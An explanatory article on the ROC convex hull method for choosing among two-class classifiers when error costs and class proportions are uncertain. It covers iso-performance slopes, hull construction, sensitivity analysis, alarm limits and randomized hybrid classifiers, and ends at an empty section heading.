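# The ROC convex hull: comparing classifiers when costs and class proportions are unknown

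## What is being compared, and why are unknown costs and class proportions a problem?

The ROC convex hull is a geometric method for comparing classifiers, rules or programs that sort cases into classes. It is used when there are two classes and nobody knows exactly what a mistake will cost or how common each class will be. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar research in the 1950s. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett of the telephone company NYNEX introduced the method to machine learning in 1997. It finds every classifier in a collection that could have the lowest cost under some combination of costs and class proportions, so the user can discard the rest.

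### Two classes, two kinds of error

A two-class classifier answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer or whether a thief has copied a phone account. By convention, the condition of interest is the positive class, even when it is something bad.

Many classifiers compute a score that tends to be higher for positives than for negatives, then label a case "positive" if its score is at or above a threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so an eye with a pressure between 10 and 40 could be either. With the threshold at 30, some diseased eyes fall below it and some healthy ones above it. Moving the threshold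 reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no threshold eliminates both because the two ranges overlap.

To see how a classifier performs, one runs it on test cases whose true class is known and counts the four possible outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer, in which flagging every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is at least 5% catches 80% of the cancers and also flags 20% of the women without cancer. Suppose 1,000 women come in and 100 of them have cancer (far more than real screening would meet, but it keeps the numbers round):

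| | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 80 true positives | 180 false positives |
| Labelled negative | 20 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

Four standard measures come straight from these counts:

- true positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ all actual positives = 80/100 = 0.80
- false positive rate (FPR) = false positives ÷ all actual negatives = 180/900 = 0.20
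- precision = true positives ÷ everything labelled positive = 80/260 ≈ 0.31
- accuracy = correct labels ÷ all cases = 800/1,000 = 0.80

The TPR is also called recall, sensitivity or hit rate, and the FPR is also called the false alarm rate. Each uses a single column of the table. Precision and accuracy mix the columns, so in general they depend on how many positives and negatives are in the sample. If only 10 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same classifier at the same threshold would catch 8 of them and raise 198 false alarms, and its precision would drop below 4%. Its TPR and FPR would still be 0.80 and 0.20. (Accuracy would also stay at 80%, but only because this classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes.) In *ROC Graphs*, Fawcett (2003) multiplied the negatives in a test set by ten and found that the plots of TPR against FPR were identical, while the plots of precision against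 recall changed dramatically.

Which classifier is best also depends on error costs and class proportions, which are not properties of the classifier. The error costs are the cost of a false positive and the cost of a false negative. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, count any benefit lost through an error as part of its cost, and ignore the costs of correct labels. The class proportions are the shares of positives and negatives among the cases the classifier will be used on. One combination of error costs and class proportions is an *operating condition*.

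### ROC space

Since a classifier's two rates do not depend on the operating condition, they make natural coordinates. ROC space is the plane with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, and each classifier is one point in it. Labelling nothing positive gives the point (0,0), with no false positives and no true positives, and labelling everything positive gives (1,1). A perfect classifier would be at (0,1), the top left corner, and in general points further up and to the left are better.

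Random labelling gives points on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). For example, a classifier that labels 70% of cases positive at random will label 70% of the positives and 70% of the negatives as positive, which gives the point (0.7, 0.7). A classifier below the diagonal is worse than chance, but reversing all of its labels moves it from (FPR, TPR) to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR), which lies above the diagonal.

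A classifier that produces scores gives one point for each threshold. Fawcett shows this with a test set of ten positives and ten negatives, sorted from the highest score to the lowest. When the threshold is above every score, the classifier labels nothing positive and the point is (0,0). Lowering the threshold to 0.9 includes the first case, a positive, so the point moves up one tenth to (0, 0.1). The second case is also positive, so the point moves up again. The third, with a score of 0.7, is negative, so the point moves right one tenth to (0.1, 0.2). The next three cases are positive and bring it to (0.1, 0.5). The point continues to move up for each positive and right for each negative until the threshold is below every score and the point reaches (1,1). The resulting staircase is the ROC curve. With more test cases, the steps get smaller and it starts to look like a curve.

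An ROC curve depends only on the order in which the scores rank the cases, so the scores need not be good probability estimates. In another of Fawcett's examples, a classifier gives six positives scores above 0.999 and four negatives scores between about 0.45 and 0.68. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies two of the ten cases, but the ranking is perfect, so the curve passes through (0,1).

Tied scores can distort an ROC curve. Suppose six positives and four negatives all have the same score. No threshold can separate them, so the curve has one real point before the group and one after it, with none between. A program that steps through the cases one at a time will still draw a staircase between the two points, and its shape will depend on the order of the cases in the file. If the positives come first, the curve goes up and then right, which makes the classifier look better than it is. If the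 negatives come first, it goes right and then up. The procedure that Provost and Fawcett use adds a single point after counting the whole group. The straight line to that point runs midway between the most and least favorable staircases. Decision trees often produce ties, since every case that ends up at the same leaf can get the same score.

### Five classifiers

The following five invented classifiers will serve as the running example.

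| Classifier | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| K | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.95 |

L has the same rates as the breast cancer rule above. Q has the rates that Swets and colleagues give for a more lenient version of that rule, which flags every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is at least 2%.

We can eliminate M from the five classifiers because L raises fewer false alarms (0.20 against 0.30) and catches more positives (0.80 against 0.75). L *dominates* M, meaning it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. As long as both kinds of error cost something, no operating condition makes M the better choice.

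The other four classifiers are harder to compare. From J to K to L to Q, both rates rise at every step, so each classifier catches more positives than the one before but also raises more false alarms, and none dominates another. Provost and Fawcett say the ROC graph is a valuable picture but does a poor job of helping anyone choose a classifier unless one dominates.

On 1,000 cases with 100 positives, L misses 20 positives and raises 180 false alarms, while Q misses 5 and raises 450. Switching from L to Q saves 15 misses but adds 270 false alarms, or 18 for each extra positive caught. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 18 times as much as a false alarm. If half of the 1,000 cases are positive instead, and each classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same, switching saves 75 misses and adds 150 false alarms, so the break-even ratio falls from 18 to 2. If a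 miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, L is better in the first population and Q is better in the second.

The best classifier can also depend on a cap on the false positive rate. A user may want the highest TPR that the cap allows, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. If each of the five classifiers is used on its own, J is the best under a cap of 0.05, K under 0.10, L under 0.20 and Q under 0.50. Provost and Fawcett open their argument with a similar example. They call a system built around one "best" classifier "brittle" because that classifier stops being the best once the cap changes.

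### Why the operating condition is so often unknown

If the designer knew the costs and class proportions, they could compute each classifier's expected cost and choose the classifier with the lowest. Provost and Fawcett argue that people seldom know these numbers precisely when they build a system, and that the numbers may change before the system goes into use or while it is running.

Their own work on telephone fraud shows how this happens. In the 1990s, thieves intercepted the identification numbers that cellular phones broadcast unencrypted and programmed them into other phones, so that someone else was billed for the calls. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) built a detector that examined each account one day at a time and raised an alarm when the day's calls looked fraudulent. They estimated the cost of a false alarm at about 5 dollars of an analyst's time, and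 the cost of a miss at 40 cents for each minute of fraudulent calling. Both costs changed with the contracts between phone companies and with the supply of fraud analysts, and the level of fraud changed dramatically from month to month.

A small change in class proportions can alter which policy is cheaper, as in the costs that Fawcett and Provost report for two trivial policies. Their test sets had 5,000 account-days, chosen so that 20% were fraudulent. Raising an alarm on every day, the policy at (1,1) in ROC space, cost 20,000 dollars, which is 4,000 false alarms at 5 dollars each. Never raising one, the policy at (0,0), was cheaper at about 18,100 dollars, or roughly 18 dollars for each missed day. If 22% of the days had been fraudulent, with the same average loss per missed day, always raising an alarm would have been cheaper, at 19,500 dollars against about 19,900. Nobody would want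 to run either policy, since the detector got the cost down to about 5,400 dollars, but their order reversed when fraud rose by only two percentage points.

Fawcett and Provost also simulated this kind of drift. They trained one detector on the 20% mix and tested it, unchanged, on mixes in which 1% to 25% of the days were fraudulent. They reset a second detector's threshold for each new mix. The second detector was consistently cheaper, and its advantage grew as the mix moved further from the one used to train the first. However, it had training data with the new mix, which a phone company would not have in advance. Fawcett and Provost remark that the level of fraud can rarely be predicted far ahead. The test also varied only the amount of fraud, whereas real thieves change their methods once a detector starts catching them, which can move the ROC points themselves.

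Fraud may be an extreme case because there is an opponent, but class proportions also change without one. Fawcett gives the examples of an epidemic that raises the share of patients who have a disease, and a change in a factory's process that raises or lowers the share of defective parts. The proportions can also be very lopsided to begin with. Provost and Fawcett describe ratios of a hundred negatives to one positive as common in fraud detection, and cite reports of ratios above a million to one in other applications. With positives that rare, even a decent-sized sample may contain only a handful, and a designer's estimate of their share could easily be off by a factor of two.

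The fraud paper ends its discussion by calling for ways to compare classifiers when costs and proportions are imprecise, and refers to the ROC convex hull paper that the same two researchers published that year. The ROC graph used in that paper was much older. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a review of the early papers, found no evidence that it was used in the Second World War, although popular accounts often trace it to wartime radar stations; British operators judged the traces on their screens by eye. The name seems to have first appeared in 1953, in reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise. Psychologists adopted the technique, and the radiologist Lee Lusted brought it into medicine in the 1960s, where it became a standard way to assess diagnostic tests. Spackman (1989), in *Signal Detection Theory*,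 was among the first to use ROC curves to compare machine learning models. Provost and Fawcett then combined the graph with decision analysis, which accounts for costs and class proportions, and with the convex hull, a construction from computational geometry.

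## Why does the convex hull pick out the classifiers that can be best?

The classifier with the lowest expected cost under an operating condition depends on a single number calculated from the error costs and class proportions. That number is also the slope of a line in ROC space, so the classifier can be found geometrically.

### From expected cost to a slope

A classifier's expected cost is the average cost of its errors per case. It misses a fraction 1 − TPR of the positives and raises a false alarm on a fraction FPR of the negatives, so:

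expected cost = (share of positives × (1 − TPR) × cost of a false negative) + (share of negatives × FPR × cost of a false positive)

Classifier L has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80. If 10% of cases are positive, a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, then misses add 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.20 to L's expected cost per case and false alarms add 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. The total is 0.38 per case, or 380 per 1,000 cases.

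Now compare two classifiers, 1 and 2, where classifier 2 has the higher TPR and also the higher FPR. Switching from 1 to 2 saves (share of positives × cost of a false negative) for each unit of extra TPR, and adds (share of negatives × cost of a false positive) for each unit of extra FPR. The two classifiers cost the same when the saving equals the addition, which rearranges to:

(TPR₂ − TPR₁) ÷ (FPR₂ − FPR₁) = (cost of a false positive × share of negatives) ÷ (cost of a false negative × share of positives) = m

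The left side is the slope of the line through the two classifiers' points. The right side depends only on the operating condition. So once the condition fixes m, any two points on a line of slope m have the same expected cost. Provost and Fawcett call this an iso-performance line. Each operating condition gives a family of parallel iso-performance lines, like contour lines on a map of cost.

To see which lines are cheaper, divide the expected cost by (share of positives × cost of a false negative):

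expected cost ÷ (share of positives × cost of a false negative) = 1 − (TPR − m × FPR)

The divisor is the cost of never raising an alarm, which is the same for every classifier. TPR − m × FPR is the fraction of that cost that a classifier saves. It is also the height at which the iso-performance line through the classifier crosses the vertical axis, so the classifier whose line crosses highest always has the lowest cost. A perfect classifier has a height of 1 and saves the whole cost. A classifier with a negative height has a higher cost than never raising an alarm.

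*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) converts a budget, the maximum acceptable cost per case, into a line of slope m. The line crosses the vertical axis at 1 minus the ratio of the budget to the cost of never raising an alarm. Classifiers on or above the line are within the budget.

m is the only part of the operating condition that affects the order of the classifiers, so very different conditions can have the same best classifier. If the classes are equally common and the two errors cost the same, m is 1. If 1% of cases are positive and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, m is also 1, so the same classifier is cheapest. Its cost will differ between the two conditions, because m determines only the ranking. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of L with Q, the break-even cost ratio was 18 with 10% positives and 2 with 50% positives,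 and both correspond to m = 0.5, the slope of the line from L to Q.

The two trivial policies in the fraud study follow the same rule. The line between their points, (0,0) and (1,1), has a slope of 1. When fraud rose from 20% to 22% of account-days, m fell past this slope, from about 1.10 to about 0.98, so the cheaper policy changed.

The value m is the increase in TPR needed to offset each unit of increase in FPR. When positives are rare or misses do little harm, m is large and extra false alarms are hard to justify. When misses do great harm, m is small and a user should accept many false alarms to catch a few more positives.

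*The VOROS* (Ratigan and Cowen, 2024) rescales m to a value t that runs from 0 to 1. This value is the share of the total cost that would come from false positives if a classifier got every case wrong. The slope of the iso-performance lines is then t ÷ (1 − t), so an m of 1 is a t of 0.5 and an m of 4.95 is a t of about 0.83. The rescaling avoids infinite slopes, which arise when misses cost nothing.

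### Why the cheapest classifier is at a corner

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ROC convex hull is the upper boundary of the smallest convex region that contains all the classifiers' points, together with (0,0) and (1,1). Those two points are included because two trivial policies are always available: never raising an alarm, which gives (0,0), and always raising one, which gives (1,1). The hull consists of straight edges that meet at corners, or vertices, and every vertex is either a classifier or one of the two trivial policies.

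For the five classifiers in the running example, the hull's vertices are (0,0), J, L, Q and (1,1). The edges between them have slopes of 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The slopes of the hull's edges always fall from left to right. If an edge were steeper than the one before it, the boundary would have a dent where they met, and a straight line across the dent would lie outside the region.

Suppose a classifier X lies below the hull, and let H be the point on the hull directly above it. H has the same FPR as X but a higher TPR, so a classifier at H would cost less than X whenever misses cost something. If H is a vertex, there is already a classifier there. Otherwise, H lies on an edge between two vertices, A and B. There may be no classifier at H, though randomly mixing A and B can produce one. Expected cost is linear in FPR and TPR, so the cost at H is a weighted average of the costs of A and B. At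 least one of them must therefore cost no more than H, and so less than X. This holds for every m, so X is never the cheapest.

Only the hull's vertices remain as candidates. We can find the best one for a given m by starting at (0,0) and moving right along the hull. Along an edge steeper than m, the added true positives outweigh the added false positives, so the expected cost falls. Along an edge shallower than m, it rises. Because the edges get flatter from left to right, the expected cost is lowest at the vertex where the slope passes from above m to below m. If an edge has a slope of exactly m, the vertices at its two ends tie.

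The same argument shows why we can't safely discard a vertex without knowing something about the operating condition. Each vertex is the single best choice for any m strictly between the slopes of its two neighboring edges. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives the example of a classifier whose neighboring edges have slopes of 2.4 and 1.5. It is the best on its curve when m is between those values, and another classifier beats it when m is outside them.

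Provost and Fawcett prove the result by contradiction. They suppose that some classifier C has a lower expected cost than every point on the hull. C cannot lie above the hull, since the hull encloses all the points. If C lies below it, the iso-performance line through C also crosses the hull, at a point with the same expected cost as C, which contradicts the assumption. They then show that one end of the edge it crosses has an expected cost at least as low, so only the vertices need to be searched. Their theorem is that a system that stores the hull classifiers, and chooses among them according to m, has the lowest expected cost under any error costs and any class proportions. They note that this cost is the lowest only among classifiers that someone has built and measured, and that a better one may exist.

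The theorem also assumes that each classifier's TPR and FPR stay fixed when the class proportions change. If the positives become harder to recognize, the points move and have to be measured again.

### K is not dominated, but it is never the cheapest

Dominance eliminated only M from the example, but the hull also eliminates K. The line from J to K has a slope of 1, so K has a lower expected cost than J only when m is below 1. The line from K to L has a slope of 2.5, so K has a lower expected cost than L only when m is above 2.5. No value of m satisfies both, so J or L beats K under every operating condition. Neither dominates K, because neither beats it under all conditions, but the hull eliminates a classifier if some rival beats it under each condition, even if it isn't the same rival each time.

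In the picture, the edge from J to L passes through (0.10, 0.60), directly above K. That point is a weighted average of J (two-thirds) and L (one-third), so K's cost always exceeds the same weighted average of their costs by the cost of missing another 5% of the positives. A replacement with the same FPR as K would need a TPR above 0.60 to be worth keeping.

K would still be useful if it were the only classifier available. Drummond and Holte define a classifier's operating range as the conditions under which it beats both trivial policies, and they find this range from the slopes of the lines that join the classifier to (0,0) and (1,1). For K these slopes are 5.5 and 0.5, so K alone would be worth using whenever m was between 0.5 and 5.5. K is eliminated because J and L are also available.

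A scoring classifier can also be ruled out at every threshold. Provost and Fawcett illustrate this with four ROC curves, one of which can never be optimal because none of its points reaches the hull.

A classifier that lies on an edge of the hull, between two vertices, can tie for the lowest expected cost but can never have the lowest alone. K and M would be two such classifiers in the running example if L did not exist. J, K, M and Q all lie on a line of slope 1, so the hull would then run straight from J to Q through K and M. At m = 1 all four would have the same expected cost. Above 1, J would have a lower expected cost than K and M, and below 1, Q would. Ratigan and Cowen count every point on such an edge as optimal at that one slope, but a user who keeps only the two endpoints loses nothing in expected cost.

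### The procedure

Provost and Fawcett set out the method in four steps:

1. Plot each classifier's FPR and TPR. For a classifier that produces scores, plot a point for each threshold.
2. Compute the convex hull of all the points, including (0,0) and (1,1).
3. For each operating condition of interest, calculate m. If the costs or proportions are uncertain, calculate a range.
4. Find the hull vertex on the line of slope m that crosses the vertical axis highest. A range of slopes gives a stretch of the hull instead of one vertex.

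The first two steps don't require knowing the costs or class proportions under which the classifier will be used. If these change, only the last two steps need to be repeated, and they take one division and a look at the list of slopes. The points in the first step are estimates from test cases, and Fawcett advises measuring the chosen classifier again on a separate set of cases, because choosing from an ROC graph is part of training.

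A simple way to do the second step is to sort the points by FPR and go through them from left to right, keeping a list of vertices so far. After adding each point, we compare the slopes of the last two segments. If the newer segment is steeper, the point between them is in a dent, so we remove it and compare again.

In the running example, the list starts with (0,0), J and K, joined by edges with slopes of 10 and 1. Adding L gives a slope of 2.5 from K to L, which is greater than 1, so K is removed. The slope from J to L is 2, which is less than 10, so J stays. Adding M gives a slope of −0.5 from L to M, which is less than 2, so L stays. Adding Q gives a slope of 1 from M to Q, which is greater than −0.5, so M is removed. The slope from L to Q is 0.5, which is less than 2, so L stays. Adding the last point, (1,1), gives a slope of 0.1, which is less than 0.5, so Q stays. The list is now (0,0),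 J, L, Q and (1,1).

The slowest step is sorting, which for n points takes time proportional to n log n, written O(n log n), so doubling a large number of classifiers slightly more than doubles the time. The sweep that follows takes time proportional to n, because each point enters the list once and leaves it at most once. *Practical Insertion-Only Convex Hull* (van der Hoog, Reinstädtler and Rotenberg, 2025) notes that classical algorithms take linear time when the points are already in order. The points on one ROC curve are in order, because lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

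Provost and Fawcett suggest a different algorithm, Quickhull, and also give its running time as O(n log n). That is only its expected time, as Ratigan and Cowen say, and some arrangements of points can make it slower. The slowdown is unlikely to matter for classifiers, because training and testing each one normally takes far longer than computing the hull.

Adding a classifier does not require recomputing the whole hull. If the new point is on or below the hull edge at its FPR, it can be discarded. If it is above the edge, it joins the hull, and any neighbors that are now in a dent are removed. For example, suppose that L is the last of the five classifiers to be added. The existing hull runs from J to Q with a slope of 1, and its height at L's FPR of 0.20 is 0.65. L has a TPR of 0.80, so it joins the hull. Before L was added, J was the best choice for m between 10 and 1, and Q for m between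 1 and 0.1. L is now the best choice for m between 2 and 0.5, and K and M, which had been on the edge from J to Q, are below the new hull.

*An optimal real time algorithm for planar convex hulls* showed that, with a suitable data structure, each update to the hull takes only O(log n) time. Provost and Fawcett value these updates more because they reduce bookkeeping than because they are fast. Researchers may train hundreds of classifiers with different algorithms and settings, and they can discard each one that does not extend the hull, along with its test results.

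Discarding the classifiers that are not on the hull is safe only while those on it remain available. If L had to be withdrawn, for example because its license expired or one of its inputs was no longer collected, a user who had deleted K and M could not get them back. In this example K and M would only tie with J and Q, but in another they might be the best choices left. Some hull algorithms support deletions. Van der Hoog and colleagues cite one that takes O(log² n) time per update, but it has to keep all the points.

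### The running example with costs

The slopes of the hull's edges determine which classifier has the lowest expected cost under each operating condition. The last two columns of this table give the cost of a miss for each value of m when a false alarm costs 1.

| m | Cheapest choice | Cost of a miss, 1% positives | Cost of a miss, 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10 | never alarm | below 9.90 | below 0.90 |
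| 10 to 2 | J | 9.90 to 49.50 | 0.90 to 4.50 |
| 2 to 0.5 | L | 49.50 to 198 | 4.50 to 18 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | Q | 198 to 990 | 18 to 90 |
| below 0.1 | always alarm | above 990 | above 90 |

At the boundary between two rows, the two choices tie. The first row applies, for example, when 1% of cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. None of the five classifiers is then worth using, although all of them are well above the diagonal.

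We can check the table by counting errors. Suppose 100 cases are positive and 9,900 are negative, and a false alarm costs 1. The last three columns give the total cost for three costs of a miss.

| Choice | False alarms | Misses | Miss costs 20 (m = 4.95) | Miss costs 100 (m = 0.99) | Miss costs 500 (m = 0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| J | 495 | 50 | **1,495** | 5,495 | 25,495 |
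| K | 990 | 45 | 1,890 | 5,490 | 23,490 |
| L | 1,980 | 20 | 2,380 | **3,980** | 11,980 |
| M | 2,970 | 25 | 3,470 | 5,470 | 15,470 |
| Q | 4,950 | 5 | 5,050 | 5,450 | **7,450** |
| Always alarm | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

When a miss costs 20, J has the lowest total cost. L catches 30 more positives than J, which saves 600, but its 1,485 extra false alarms cost far more. L even costs more than never raising an alarm. When a miss costs 100, L has the lowest total cost by a wide margin, and when a miss costs 500, Q has the lowest.

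K has the second-lowest cost when a miss costs 20. When a miss costs 100, K costs slightly less than J, but L costs less than both. Relative to the cost of never raising an alarm, K comes closest to the lowest cost when a miss costs 49.50. J and L then tie at 2,970, and K costs 3,217.50.

Points on the same iso-performance line have the same cost, even if their errors differ. J, K, M and Q come close to this in the middle cost column. Their false alarms range from 495 to 4,950, but their costs are all between 5,450 and 5,495, because they lie on a line of slope 1 and the iso-performance lines have a slope m of 0.99.

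Real classifiers produce similar tables of slopes, sometimes with more rows. Provost and Fawcett report these tables for four public datasets on which they had compared several learning algorithms. For recognizing vehicles, bagged decision trees, which combine the votes of many trees trained on random resamples of the data, were best for every m. For finding grass in images of roads, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was best for m below 0.38, and bagged trees were best above it.

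On a third dataset, of satellite images, the hull had seven stretches from four methods. Naive Bayes was best for m up to 0.05 and bagged trees from 0.05 to 0.22. Two versions of a nearest-neighbor method alternated from 0.22 to 31.14, and bagged trees were best again above that. A method can be best in two separate ranges because it contributes a whole curve of points, and different parts of the curve can reach the hull. Some of the narrower stretches, such as the one from 2.60 to 3.11, may be accidents of the test data.

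### Sensitivity analysis

A user who does not know m exactly can often put limits on it. In a sensitivity analysis, the user checks whether the choice of classifier changes anywhere within those limits.

In an example from Provost and Fawcett, there are five negatives for every positive, a false alarm costs between 10 and 20 dollars, and a miss costs between 200 and 250 dollars. The smallest possible m, with the cheapest false alarm and the most expensive miss, is 5 × 10 ÷ 250 = 1/5. The largest, with the most expensive false alarm and the cheapest miss, is 5 × 20 ÷ 200 = 1/2. On their graph, a single classifier is the best throughout this range, and only its threshold needs fine adjustment. So choosing a classifier doesn't require more precise cost estimates.

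By contrast, when m could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3, three different classifiers are each the best for some values of m, so better estimates of the costs and class proportions would be worth having.

In the running example, Q is best throughout the first range, tying with L only at the end, where m = 1/2. In the second range, L is best up to m = 2 and J is best beyond that. K and M can be ruled out wherever m falls in either range.

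Uncertainty about the class proportions widens the range in the same way. If there could be anywhere from four to six negatives per positive, m could be as low as 4 × 10 ÷ 250 = 0.16 or as high as 6 × 20 ÷ 200 = 0.60, and at the upper end L could be the best classifier. This range may be too wide, because the extreme values may not all occur together. If false alarms are usually expensive when misses are, for instance because both costs depend on wages, the true range of m is narrower.

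The range of slopes identifies the candidates but does not show how much their expected costs differ. A plot of expected cost shows this more easily, though here the difference is simple to calculate. At the upper limit, there are 600 negatives for every 100 positives, and L costs 6,400 dollars against 7,000 for Q. At the lower limit, there are 400 negatives for every 100 positives, and L costs 5,800 dollars against 3,250 for Q. Choosing Q could therefore cost up to 600 dollars more than choosing L, while choosing L could cost up to 2,550 dollars more than choosing Q. A user who had to choose without learning more would probably choose Q.

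### Limits that are not costs

The first section found that K is the best of the five classifiers when the FPR may not exceed 0.10. This is consistent with the proof, which is about minimizing expected cost. A cap on the FPR rules out classifiers regardless of their expected cost, and one of those may be the classifier that would have beaten K.

Hospitals have caps of this kind. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that warn staff when a patient's condition may be getting worse. It compares costs using iso-performance lines, but adds two limits that staff often need. One is a minimum precision, because people start to ignore alarms that are usually false. The paper cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be correct. The other limit is capacity, the number of alarms staff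 have time to answer.

A minimum precision and a maximum number of alarms can each be drawn as a straight line in ROC space. The line for minimum precision passes through (0,0), and only classifiers on or above it meet the limit. Its slope is (minimum precision × share of negatives) ÷ ((1 − minimum precision) × share of positives). The line for the maximum number of alarms slopes down to the right, and only classifiers on or below it meet the limit.

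Suppose that a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate, and a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm. Then m is 0.3, and Q has the lowest cost of the five classifiers. But the line for a precision of 28.5% has a slope of about 3.6, and the line from (0,0) to Q has a slope of only 1.9, so Q's precision is too low. The line from (0,0) to L has a slope of 4, so L is precise enough, and it has the lowest cost of the classifiers that are.

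Now suppose the staff can also answer no more than 150 alarms. L would raise 260, K 145 and J 95, so only J and K are left. K has the lower cost, at 1,440 against 1,545 for J. K is now the best single classifier the ward can use, though a random mixture of J and L would do better within the same limits. Without such limits, K would never be the best choice, whatever the costs and class proportions.

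## Can a system perform at a point between two classifiers?

A system can perform at any point on the line between two classifiers if it chooses between them at random. This isn't necessary for minimizing expected cost, because some corner of the hull always does at least as well. Random choice helps when there is a limit on false alarms, or on the number of cases that staff can review, because the best point within the limit usually falls partway along an edge.

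### Choosing at random

Take two classifiers, A and B, and a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p. For each new case, toss the coin and use B's label if it lands heads and A's label if it lands tails. A fraction p of the negatives then get B's label and the rest get A's, so on average:

FPR of the mixture = (1 − p) × FPR of A + p × FPR of B

The same reasoning for the positives gives:

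TPR of the mixture = (1 − p) × TPR of A + p × TPR of B

Both rates move the same fraction p of the way from A to B, so the mixture lies on the straight line between A and B, and it covers the whole line as p goes from 0 to 1. This only requires the toss to be independent of the case. The p that gives a particular FPR is (target FPR − FPR of A) ÷ (FPR of B − FPR of A).

If the FPR may not exceed 0.10, the best single classifier in the running example is K, with a TPR of 0.55. A mix of J and L with an FPR of 0.10 has a higher TPR. The formula gives p = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.20 − 0.05) = 1/3, so the system uses L one time in three and J otherwise. Its TPR is (2/3 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0.80) = 0.60.

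The mixture beats K even though the coin adds no information about the cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and L flags every case that J flags. The mixture always flags the 95 cases that J flags and never flags the 740 that L clears, so the coin affects only the 165 cases in between, of which 30 are positive and 135 are negative. Flagging a third of these at random adds an average of 10 true positives and 45 false alarms to J's totals. K also raises 45 more false alarms than J but catches only 5 more positives, so it does worse than a random selection from L's extra cases.

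Mixing also helps when the cap on FPR is lower than the FPR of every classifier. Under a cap of 0.02, the only policy available without mixing is never to raise an alarm, which detects no positives. Using J for two cases in five and raising no alarm for the rest gives a TPR of 0.20.

Fairlearn, a software library for reducing unfairness in classifiers, can choose randomly between two thresholds on the same score. In an example from its documentation, a program predicts which patients will return to hospital and must have the same TPR for women and men. For women, the program uses a threshold of about 0.110 with probability 0.63 and one of about 0.096 otherwise. Women who score above both thresholds always get a positive label, and those who score between them get one with probability 0.37.

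Precision does not follow the straight line that mixtures trace in ROC space. On the 1,000 cases, the mixture flags 60 positives and 90 negatives, so its precision is 40%. Averaging J's precision of 53% and L's of 31% in the proportions of the mixture would give 45%. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, warn weather forecasters that joining two points with a straight line on a plot of precision against recall can show performance that no mixture achieves.

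### The hybrid classifier

In *Robust Classification Systems for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett (1998) used the hull to build a system they call a hybrid classifier. It stores the classifiers at the hull's corners and takes two inputs, a case and a target FPR. If one of the stored classifiers has exactly that FPR, the system uses it. Otherwise, it makes a weighted random choice between the two classifiers at the ends of the hull edge that spans the target FPR.

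Raising the target FPR moves the system along the hull from (0,0) toward (1,1). A user who knows the costs and class proportions can calculate the right target. Otherwise, the user can adjust it based on feedback, lowering it if there are too many false alarms and raising it if the system finds too few cases.

Provost and Fawcett prove that the hybrid does at least as well as any of the available classifiers for several goals. Two of these goals, minimizing expected cost and maximizing accuracy, require only the classifiers at the corners of the hull. Maximizing accuracy is the same as minimizing expected cost when both kinds of error cost the same.

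They also prove more generally that, for any measure that never falls when TPR rises or FPR falls, some point on the hull scores at least as well as any available classifier. Moving straight up from a classifier to the hull raises the TPR without changing the FPR, so the measure cannot fall. But the best point on the hull may not be a corner. For example, some researchers score classifiers by the geometric mean of TPR and 1 − FPR. J and Q each score about 0.69 on this measure. If they were the only classifiers available, choosing between them with a fair coin would give an FPR of 0.275 and a TPR of 0.725, which scores 0.725. If L is available, there is no need to mix, since L alone scores 0.80.

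Mixing is usually necessary under a cap on the FPR. The best point is where a vertical line at the cap meets the hull. This point is a corner only if the cap equals some classifier's FPR.

A limit on the number of cases that staff can review works in a similar way. The number of cases the system flags, (TPR × number of positives) + (FPR × number of negatives), must stay within the limit. The best point is where the line for the limit crosses the hull. For the earlier hospital ward, with its limit of 150 alarms, this point is the same mixture of J and L as before, with 60 true positives and 90 false alarms. Its cost is 1,290, against 1,440 for K, and its precision of 40% is well above the ward's minimum.

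Even if staff rank the cases by score and work down the list until they run out of time, someone still has to choose the ranking. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which the best ranking depends on how many cases staff will review. There are 100 cases, half of them positive. One ranking puts 20 certain positives at the top and the other 80 cases in random order below them. Another puts 20 certain negatives at the bottom and the other 80 in random order above them. The first is better if staff review fewer than 50 cases, and the second is better if they review more.

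At exactly 50 the two rankings tie, each finding about 31 positives on average, while the hybrid finds 35. For each case, the hybrid tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flag it if it is in the top 20 of the first ranking or if it is in the top 80 of the second. It therefore always flags the 20 certain positives, never flags the 20 certain negatives, and flags each of the remaining 60 cases half the time. It finds more positives because neither ranking alone separates out both groups of 20.

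### Limits that exclude the whole hull

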